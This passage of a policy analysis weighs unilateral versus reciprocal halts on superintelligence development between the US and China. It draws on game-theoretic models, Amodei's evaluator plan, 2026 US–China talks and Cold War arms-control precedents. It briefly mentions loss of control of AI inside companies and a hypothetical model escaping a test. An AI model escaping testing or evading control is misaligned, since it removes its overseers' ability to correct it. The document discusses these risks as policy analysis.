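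An agreement can also weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop advancing but keep adding chips, so a country that cheats later can move faster. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. Two years later, it would need less than six. With Gan's illustrative values, the agreement is worth keeping for just under 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement never starts. An open-ended halt would therefore probably need limits on chips as well as on training.

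The table values a mutual halt at 0.90, assuming nobody else builds superintelligence. If a third country had a 20% chance of building it, and that outcome were worth 0.40 to America, the same as a Chinese race, the halt would be worth 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80. That is no better for America than racing alone.

**Sabotage.** A country that falls behind might attack its rival's data centres. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China with this option. In the model, cooperation gives both countries the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Root finds that shared existential risks could still create conditions for cooperation. Adding sabotage to the invented table would lower the value of racing, since neither country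 could be sure of finishing without being attacked. It might also make a halt safer if each country could disable the other's secret projects in time.

Even if both countries prefer to stop, they might still race because each misjudges the other. In *Racing to Ruin*, each company is unsure whether its competitor is reasonable or will never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

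This kind of mistake can also be self-fulfilling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that Washington's talk of a race to superintelligence could provoke Beijing into racing.

In the invented table, trusting China too much is the worse mistake if China's choice doesn't depend on America's. If America thinks China is 80% likely to stop and the true figure is 40%, it stops and loses about 0.10 compared with racing. If it makes the opposite mistake, it races and loses only about 0.03. But if China would have stopped and races only because America does, America's distrust lowers its result from 0.90 to 0.63, a loss of 0.27.

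## Decide whether to move first or wait for a matching commitment

A government can move in stages, attach conditions and watch how the other side responds, rather than make the single decision assumed in the invented table. The proposals differ mainly in how much the United States would do before China did anything. The table below lists them, starting with the most unilateral.

| Option | What sets it off | How it could fail | How failure would show |
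|---|---|---|---|
| Stop regardless | An American law or decision | China carries on and overtakes | Chinese models pass the best American ones and keep improving |
| Slow down by no more than the lead | America's own estimate of its lead | The lead is smaller than it looked, or a theft wipes it out | New Chinese models arrive sooner than expected |
| Take a cheap first step and invite a reply | Nothing for the first step, a Chinese reply for the next | China takes the benefit and does nothing | A date set in advance passes without a matching step |
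| Promise to stop if the rival does | Proof that the rival has stopped | Each waits for the other, or one cheats | Both repeat the promise but nobody negotiates inspections |
| Act only under a signed treaty | Enough countries joining | The treaty comes too late or never | Talks drag on while AI keeps improving |

### Stopping regardless

Hardly anyone in this debate wants America to give up advanced AI regardless of what China does. Bernie Sanders's moratorium would start without waiting for China, but it would stop data-centre construction, not the training of models. ControlAI wants each country to ban superintelligence itself, even if no other country does. If ControlAI is right that nobody could control such a system, a country has no reason to wait for others, because it loses nothing by declining to build a machine that could overthrow it. But Leahy and Alfour oppose a US-only ban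 on new data centres, which they think would require a "leap of faith" that other countries would respond in kind.

If America stopped everything alone, it might not find out for some time that the policy had failed. The clearest sign would be a Chinese model better than the best American one, but its developer might have used it internally for months before releasing it. America would therefore need to keep testing Chinese models and decide beforehand what result would make it start again, which would make the halt partly reciprocal.

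### Slowing down within the lead

Dario Amodei says democracies should slow down only as much as they can without losing their lead over China. This answers the China objection, since China would never get ahead, but it also limits how much time a slowdown can gain.

Suppose America leads by seven months, and a dangerous level of AI is 12 months away for American companies at their present pace. China, at the same pace, would get there in 19 months. America could spread its 12 months of progress over 19 months, which would give it seven extra months for safety work. With a four-month lead, it would gain four months. In both cases, America would reach the dangerous level at the same time as China.

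Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels. America's lead of four to nine months is too short for the rule alone to provide that, so he needs a longer lead or a slower China. If Chinese companies progressed 20% more slowly because they had fewer new American models to learn from, they would need almost 24 months in the example above, and America would gain almost 12 months. This explains why his plan combines slower progress at home with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

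*America First*, an essay in an online newsletter, argues that American companies could agree to release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. Chinese companies would then have less to copy, so publicly available AI would advance more slowly while America kept its lead. The author calls this speculation and proposes testing it by measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what American models have already shown in public. If that share is high, American action alone might work nearly as well as a global agreement, and much sooner.

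That measurement would be useful whether or not one supports a ban. But slower releases would do little to prevent loss of control of AI systems inside the companies.

The rule also depends on knowing the lead to within a month or two, which current estimates aren't precise enough to show, and on nobody stealing the best model. Leahy and Alfour say American companies have been giving away strategic assets for years by publishing important techniques, neglecting security and losing trained staff to Chinese companies. They write that unauthorised people had already gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, and they repeat a rumour that it leaked to China. The rumour is weak evidence, but a government planning to use its lead to work on safety would do well to improve security first.

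### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September 2026 plan has three steps. Anthropic can take the first alone, the second needs the whole industry in democratic countries, and the third needs China. He says the steps don't have to happen strictly in that order.

In the first step, each frontier company would let outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, work inside it with much the same access as employees. According to ABC News, they would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Regulators already sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before dealing with safety.

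Evaluators would make it possible to check a later promise to slow AI down, at least in America, though they would not slow it down by themselves. They would probably cost little, judging by Scott Alexander's estimates in Astral Codex Ten. That makes them a good example of a first step America could take alone, because it would lose little if China never reciprocated.

They would also be a fair test of China's interest. A Chinese company could respond by giving similar access to evaluators both governments trusted, or at least by publishing its own test results. Washington would have to say what response it wanted and by when, or nobody could tell if the step had failed. Amodei's plan presents evaluators mainly as a model for other American companies, so China might reasonably not realise that anyone wanted it to respond.

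The slowdown would happen in the second step, when companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so Amodei thinks parts of the agreement would need government support. Trump rejected a slowdown within days, and the second step has been stalled in Washington since then, regardless of China's position.

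The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". ABC News reports that Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty:

1. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. Tests of new models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

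He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

The comparison with arms control works if both countries slow down by about the same amount, because their relative positions then hardly change. It works less well for verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but to enforce a limit on the speed of AI progress, they would have to judge how quickly models were improving inside a company and how much of that improvement came from AI instead of people.

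The agreements that are easiest to reach would also do the least to limit superintelligence. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons, for example, would still let both countries build any AI they liked. The first step gains almost no time, and the rule about the lead limits the second to a few months if China keeps going at full speed. Amodei's best chance of gaining a year or two is therefore the third step, in which he asks China to cooperate while also wanting to deny its companies chips.

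### Promising to stop if the other side does

Promising to pause only if rivals do too is supposed to remove the fear of stopping alone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if everyone else paused too. In February 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was open to a mutual slowdown with China if each side could verify the other's compliance.

The RealClearWire opinion piece *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) also urged Trump to make a deal with China to prevent a race to dangerous superintelligence. It appealed to his preference for one-on-one talks with other leaders and his record of reaching agreements that others had thought impossible.

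In the same month that Amodei expressed this openness, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause, whatever its competitors did, if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. The change moved the company from the most unilateral position towards a conditional one. One can argue in its defense that a single company's pause would do little if its rivals continued, and that Anthropic might have abandoned the promise anyway once it became hard to keep.

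But that defence creates a problem for conditional promises too, because if a company can withdraw a commitment when competition makes it costly, Chinese officials have little reason to rely on its next one. American negotiators would need to back any offer to stop with a law or a binding agreement, not just the companies' word.

Amodei's view of the danger has also changed. In his earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that companies would have a fair amount of incentive to continue "absent very strong evidence of danger". By September 2026 he had seen enough evidence to call for a slowdown, though he still wanted America to stay ahead.

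Many people in the industry want a way to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, now has signatures from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, up from 1,171. They include Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research. It asks for the tools to slow down but doesn't commit any signatory, company or country to using them.

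Some signatories added comments explaining why they wanted an international effort. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that a badly designed version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

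All of them signed in a personal capacity, and they have an obvious interest in a slowdown that doesn't leave their employers behind. Their statement is still useful evidence about premise 3, that China would carry on if America stopped, because it shows that some of the people who know the industry best expect every competitor, including American ones, to carry on if a rival stopped.

A promise to stop "if China stops" can only work if America can verify that China has stopped. Companies train models in ordinary-looking buildings and may use them for months before announcing them, so a Chinese developer that announced nothing might have stopped or might be hiding its progress. If America couldn't tell which, it would either keep going out of caution, and the promise would never take effect, or stop on trust, which would amount to a unilateral ban. Verification also has to continue after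 both sides stop, and it has to catch cheating quickly. Discovering it after a year would be of little use if the cheater needed only six months to get decisively ahead. China would need the same assurance about American companies. Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide some of it if Beijing trusted them, but China has no equivalent yet.

### Waiting for a treaty

A treaty removes the risk of stopping alone, because nobody has to act until enough others have joined. The MIRI draft and ControlAI's proposal would punish countries that broke the rules. In Leahy and Alfour's examples, a country that built data centres above an agreed size could face export controls, and one that automated too much of its economy or put general-purpose AI in command of its forces could face sanctions or a trade embargo. They add that inspections would also reassure China, making its leaders less likely to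 escalate out of fear of a secret American project.

The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, thinks even this kind of agreement should start from a wider group than Amodei's coalition of democracies. In *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, it calls for a UN General Assembly process on verification before the next major leap in capability. It wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set the standards, and it wants a body with broad legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

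China has asked for AI governance through the United Nations since 2023, so it might find the UN easier to accept than a venue run by Washington, but the Trump administration would not. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in September that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected "a globalist scheme of control".

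The main danger of waiting for a matching commitment is that it could take too long. Even if governments had already started talks, they would struggle to agree on inspections, penalties and a list of members within the six to twelve months that Amodei allowed in his September warning. A politician who says that America should stop only under a treaty may mean it, or may be choosing the condition least likely to be met. It is easy to tell which, because someone who sincerely wants a treaty will also support the talks and verification research it would need.

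### Where US–China talks stand

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) credits the May meeting with helping to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". The later meetings had more definite results, but neither produced a limit on AI development.

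American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Washington in September, just before the summit, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents. The American side proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

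Trump's public position was different. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) quotes him on 24 September as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Department of Justice. Conditional commitments can deadlock in this way, with each government citing the other's reluctance as a reason to do nothing.

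A day later the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about incidents. Another exchange is due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The dialogue's name is therefore no evidence that the two governments are discussing superintelligence in the usual sense, let alone a ban on it.

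Both governments confirmed the incident channel. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The article found no major breakthroughs but reported that analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. In the Chinese account of the talks, Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

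Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. If the channel covered only national security threats, a Chinese company might not have to report a model that escaped from a test and did little damage, even though American safety researchers would badly want to know about it.

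Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Trump told the summit that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, but accepted that AI's harmful aspects needed careful management. After meeting Xi, he spoke of joint guardrails. He told Fox News that both leaders supported safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

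News coverage of the same day gives opposite impressions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders reached an agreement and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasizes their differences. Both accounts fit what Trump said if he objects to rules from an international body but not to an arrangement between two leaders.

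On 20 November Bessent described a more specific result to CNBC, saying the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. Eight days later neither side had explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

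The Chinese record of the meeting is much thinner. It comes from Xinhua, the state news agency, and appears on the Chinese government's website.

| Subject | American and press accounts | Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Both leaders support them and will work on reasonable ones | Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks |
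| Guardrails | An agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" | No mention |
| Human control | People will always take part in military decisions that use AI | Xi says AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning military decisions |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, about what the two countries "should" do. The same account reports that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it reports no agreement on AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account has Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on.

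Trump and Bessent may not have been exaggerating. Governments leave things out of their summaries for many reasons, and Beijing may prefer to settle details before announcing them. But a legislator shouldn't treat the guardrails as a Chinese commitment until a Chinese text contains them. Even then, a rule that keeps people involved in military decisions would limit how armies use AI without limiting how capable AI models may be.

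The promised exchange on AI is also worth checking. The Korea Times took the White House's November date for it to mean the Shenzhen meeting itself. If that is right, the two leaders held the exchange at a meeting that also covered tariffs, farm exports and oil shipments, which would have left little time for anything as technical as verification.

So far the talks resemble the third option in the table, small first steps that invite a reply. The incident channel requires almost nothing of either side and could help in an emergency. Signs of progress towards a real limit would include a published definition of an incident, regular meetings between technical experts, and a first joint trial of a method for checking what a data centre is doing.

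### Good faith or lost bargaining power

Supporters of a first move argue that if both countries would prefer to stop but each expects the other to race, one of them has to act to change that expectation. Saying it will stop is not enough, because a government that intended to cheat would say the same thing, but taking a step that requires a sacrifice is more convincing.

America is also better placed than China to move first. It is ahead, so it can slow down for a few months without falling behind, whereas China would fall further behind. Chinese commentators complain that a slowdown would lock in America's advantage, which would be harder to argue if America had already given up some of it. Moving first can also be worthwhile even if China doesn't reciprocate. For example, outside evaluators might discover a dangerous model at an American company whether or not any Chinese company let them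 in.

Opponents answer that America should halt only in exchange for concessions from China. Once American companies had stopped, China would already have what it wanted from a deal and would have less reason to accept inspectors in return. In its paper on the race to 2028, Anthropic says the main task for democracies is to avoid "squandering our advantage" by making it easier for China to catch up. Washington could still offer chip exports, but chips are what Chinese developers most lack, so trading chips for a halt would make it easier for China to race if the deal collapsed.

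A small first step can be worthwhile with a much lower chance of persuading China than a full halt would need. To illustrate this with the invented values from the previous section, suppose that China will race unless an American move persuades it to stop. America gets 0.63 if both race, 0.90 if both stop and 0.40 if it stops alone for good. Stopping first is then worthwhile only if it has at least a 46% chance of persuading China. A smaller step that lowers America's value by 0.01 is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a mutual halt by about four percentage points. Someone who doubts that Beijing would follow an American halt could therefore still favour smaller steps such as embedded evaluators, an incident channel or joint research on verification.

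A deadline would limit how much of its lead America could lose by taking a larger step. America could halt for three months and announce that it would resume unless China had stopped by then and let inspectors in. If it led by seven months, it would lose at most three of them, and it could still offer a longer halt in negotiations. Three months is very little time to arrange inspections, so the two governments would have to prepare them beforehand. America would also face strong pressure to extend the deadline if talks seemed to be going well.

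Small steps have the opposite weakness, since the country taking them may give up too little to convince anyone. Amodei's rule has this problem. If America slows down only as much as its lead allows, China is never better off than before, and Chinese officials have little reason to see the slowdown as a concession. BigGo Finance reports that Washington also tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. That may have strengthened its bargaining position, but it would have made any gesture of good faith at the same time hard to believe.

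China could also move first. Z.AI could publish the risk framework it promised in Seoul in 2024, which would require almost nothing of the company and give away no advantage in capability. Beijing could put the "minimum guardrails" into a Chinese text, or propose its own definition of an AI incident. American officials who want a reciprocal commitment could ask for any of these now, before deciding whether to slow down.

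## Compare earlier cases of one side stopping first

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried being the first to stop. After President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them but secretly expanded its own programme. President Kennedy's 1963 offer to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere led to a treaty within eight weeks. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, waited almost 19 months for the United States to join him, and then started again. These cases support small first steps that the other side can see and respond to much more than they support an open-ended halt to work as valuable and as easy to hide as superintelligence research.

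### Osgood's method for going first

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, worked out how one country might move first without risking much. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports that he told a meeting at Harvard that every hostile move in the Cold War brought a matching one, which confirmed each side's picture of the other as an enemy. He hoped that peaceful moves would bring matching replies too. One example was a two-way early-warning system, which would show that America did not intend to strike first.

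Osgood called his method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes the rules from his 1962 book. A government should announce each step in advance, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and openly invite some kind of reply. It should keep taking steps for a considerable time even if no reply comes, but take bigger risks only as the other side responds. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each step should be small enough to reverse safely and large enough to convince the rival that something has changed.

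*Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compares GRIT with two stricter methods. In tit-for-tat, a government takes one step and does nothing more until its rival matches it. In conditional reciprocity, the government says exactly what it wants in return and makes its own action depend on getting it.

### Biological weapons: a treaty and two decades of cheating

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He did not make this conditional on anything the Soviet Union did. The United States gave up little, because a six-month government review had found that the weapons offered it no compelling military advantage, and it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

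At first the Soviet Union seemed to respond well. In 1971 it dropped its opposition to a British proposal for a treaty, and both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Nixon (1969) had said he would seek "necessary safeguards" in the text, but American and Soviet negotiators removed the British provisions for on-site inspection. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing.

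That programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight were factories that together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. It was by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In October 1989, almost 18 years after the expansion began, the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow about the programme as many as 15 times in 14 months. Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, but when Leitenberg testified in 2014, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

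The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best example for people who insist that both sides stop and accept inspections, because it shows that a rival can respond to a unilateral halt by signing a treaty and then breaking it for decades. It also weakens the hope that Chinese developers would slow down without American models to copy. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American programme, yet Soviet scientists carried on for 20 years after that programme ended. However, they were slow to turn their research into weapons, and in 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted of older, genetically unmodified strains.

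Supporters of going first can answer that the American halt probably did not cause the cheating. The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. America also lost little security, since the Soviet delivery systems could not reach any of the continental United States except Alaska. The likely targets were in Europe and China, so America's allies bore more of the risk.

Even after Nixon's announcement, an American disinformation operation used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the false reports did not influence Moscow's decision to cheat. But a country that halted AI development would need to make sure its own intelligence services weren't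 telling its rival that the halt was fake.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop nuclear tests if Western countries did too. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year once negotiations on a permanent ban began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all carried out last-minute tests that autumn. From early November, none of them tested for almost three years, although they had no treaty and no inspectors.

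*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects the American records. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had told the White House that the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon by the end of 1958, so a halt to testing would preserve its advantage. But TIME reported that the halt seriously hindered American research on compact weapons with less fallout.

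The negotiations stalled over inspections. Scientists from both sides had agreed that about 170 monitoring stations could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. But the instruments could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Washington wanted 20 inspections a year and Moscow offered three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A country that is behind may therefore refuse inspections even if it is not cheating, so if China objects to inspectors in its data centres, that alone would not show that it is cheating.

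The US Air Force had also greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, which made cheating look easier to hide than it was. The work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, citing international tension and the French tests. America resumed underground tests two weeks later, and the two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

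Supporters of a first move can point out that two bitter enemies held back for nearly three years without a treaty. Opponents can reply that the Soviet Union ended the moratorium when it suited Soviet leaders. A third country's progress also gave the Soviet Union an excuse to leave. A halt by America and China would face the same problem if, for instance, a French company kept training larger models.

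### Kennedy's offer and a treaty in eight weeks

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more eager to reach an agreement. On 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he called this pledge "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" but hoped it would help achieve one. On 5 August, American, British and Soviet ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

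This case fits Osgood's method best. Kennedy's step was small, public and easy to reverse, and it invited a reply. Khrushchev told an American negotiator that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt. Bunn and Holloway accept that the speech resembled GRIT in trying to change how Soviet leaders saw America, but they class the test halt itself as conditional reciprocity. It isn't clear that Kennedy was consciously following Osgood. According to the Belfer Center article, Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, recalled not hearing of GRIT until years later and said Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

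The quick result had other causes besides the speech. Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had been exchanging secret messages, and Kennedy announced in the same speech that high-level talks would soon begin in Moscow. The negotiators also avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. America gave up little, because it could still use those tests to improve its weapons. Fallout had also turned public opinion around the world against atmospheric tests, which gave both governments a reason to stop even if they didn't trust each other.

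Kennedy had hoped the treaty would pressure China to give up its nuclear programme, but China refused to sign and tested its first bomb 14 months later. France also refused, and both countries tested in the atmosphere for years.

Other reciprocal steps followed the speech, including limits on producing nuclear material and cuts to troops in Germany. But the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, thought the exchange began to stall by the autumn of 1963 partly because it was working too well. The Soviet Union had started making its own offers, and Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood. American allies objected, and an election was approaching. A president who invites China to reply to a first step on AI should therefore decide beforehand how far to go if China accepts.

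### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

On 30 July 1985, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined in. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda, according to TIME, which called the halt "rather self-serving". In December, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that if the United States also stopped, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating. This was a large concession, because the Soviet government had refused to let foreigners near its most sensitive military sites.

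It still did not persuade Reagan to stop testing. Two weeks later, the White House called a complete test ban a long-term goal for a time when nuclear deterrence was no longer so essential, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Reagan wanted better ways to measure the size of each test, which would help enforce existing limits without ending the tests. Gorbachev extended his moratorium several times, then ended it in February 1987.

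The Soviet Union lost almost 19 months of testing and did not get the American halt it wanted. Its moratorium may have contributed to two smaller steps. Talks on nuclear testing began in July 1986, and in 1988 each country let the other's scientists attend a test at its own site. But Reagan had also proposed such visits, so this progress cannot be credited to the moratorium alone.

This case supports people who want a matching commitment before their own side stops. Gorbachev followed much of Osgood's advice by announcing his step, inviting a reply and continuing when none came, but the United States still wanted to test nuclear weapons. Better verification doesn't help much when a rival values the activity itself. The same would apply to an American halt on AI if Chinese leaders wanted superintelligence for its own sake, or to a Chinese halt if American leaders did.

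Gorbachev had more success in October 1991, when he announced another one-year halt. In 1992 the US Congress restricted American tests and set a date to end them, unless another country was still testing. The United States stopped testing that year, and all five main nuclear powers signed a complete test ban in 1996. Gorbachev's offer was much the same as in 1985, but Washington had less reason to refuse it with the Cold War over.

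The Reagan administration tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985, even though the Soviet Union had stopped testing such weapons. Congress then cut off money for further tests against objects in space, as long as the Soviet Union did not resume its own. American legislators could respond similarly to a Chinese limit on AI, even if the president would not.

### Which first steps got a response

Most of the successful first steps from 1953 to 1997 that Bunn and Holloway studied were conditional. They believe secret talks came before all the successful conditional steps taken in the 1960s after the Cuban missile crisis. The talks gave the leader taking the first step some idea of how the rival would respond, and the condition helped that leader answer critics at home.

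The most important exception was Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever NATO did. Bunn and Holloway think this produced more important long-term results than any other step they considered, because it changed how the West saw the Soviet Union. NATO made concessions in return, and the cuts helped end the Cold War. But Soviet conservatives thought NATO had given too little, and many of them supported the failed coup against Gorbachev in 1991.

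Khrushchev had tried the same approach with less success. He cut Soviet forces by more than two million troops between 1953 and 1961, but the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda forced on him by a weak economy. Even a very large concession may not convince a rival who can find a selfish reason for it. If America halted AI development while investors were losing confidence in AI, Beijing might dismiss the halt in the same way.

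### Do these cases carry over to superintelligence?

An arms-control precedent is useful here only if the situations are similar enough. The table compares them on four tests.

| Test | Biological weapons, 1969 | Atmospheric tests, 1963 | All nuclear tests, 1985 | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it useful to the side giving it up? | Very little | Somewhat, but underground tests could replace them | Yes | Potentially very useful, if people could control it |
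| Could others see cheating? | Not reliably | Yes, from a distance | Mostly, especially with the inspectors Gorbachev offered | They could see large data centres, but not what the chips were doing |
| Could cheating decide the contest? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly |
| Could the side that stopped start again? | Yes, but it would have to rebuild | Yes, within weeks | Yes, within weeks | Yes, but perhaps too late to catch up |

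**Usefulness.** Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his government thought it could do without. America would give up far more by halting AI development, unless superintelligence is uncontrollable and therefore useless to whoever builds it. Nixon similarly said that the consequences of biological weapons might be impossible to control, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme anyway. A technology's danger to its owner may therefore not deter every government.

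AI training is more like an underground nuclear test than an atmospheric one, because outsiders can detect activity but cannot tell what it is. Governments could follow the 1963 test ban treaty, which left underground tests legal, and limit only what they can see from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres. They might agree on that quickly, but companies could still advance AI in other ways, much as the superpowers kept improving their weapons through underground tests.

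The precedents are weakest on **decisive cheating**. Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence" against secret tests, according to a record Burr and Montford collected. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, accepted some risk of cheating because he thought a world without a test ban would be more dangerous. Both positions made sense because a few hidden tests would not have destroyed America's ability to retaliate. If one hidden project could produce a controllable superintelligence, catching most cheating might not be enough. McNamara's comparison between the risk of cheating and the risk of having no ban still applies, but both risks are much larger with superintelligence.

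America could resume nuclear tests two weeks after the Soviet Union did because it still had its laboratories and test sites. An AI company that paused could also restart quickly, but it would not recover the months it had lost. Outside evaluators and joint safety tests fit Osgood's method better than a halt does, because a government could end them at any time without having fallen behind.

Kennedy's offer is the best model for an American first step on AI. He stopped an activity that the Soviet Union could monitor, for only as long as others did the same, and he already had private contact with Khrushchev. The US–China dialogue on AI could provide similar contact, especially if officials used it to agree on what would count as a reply before either government announced anything.
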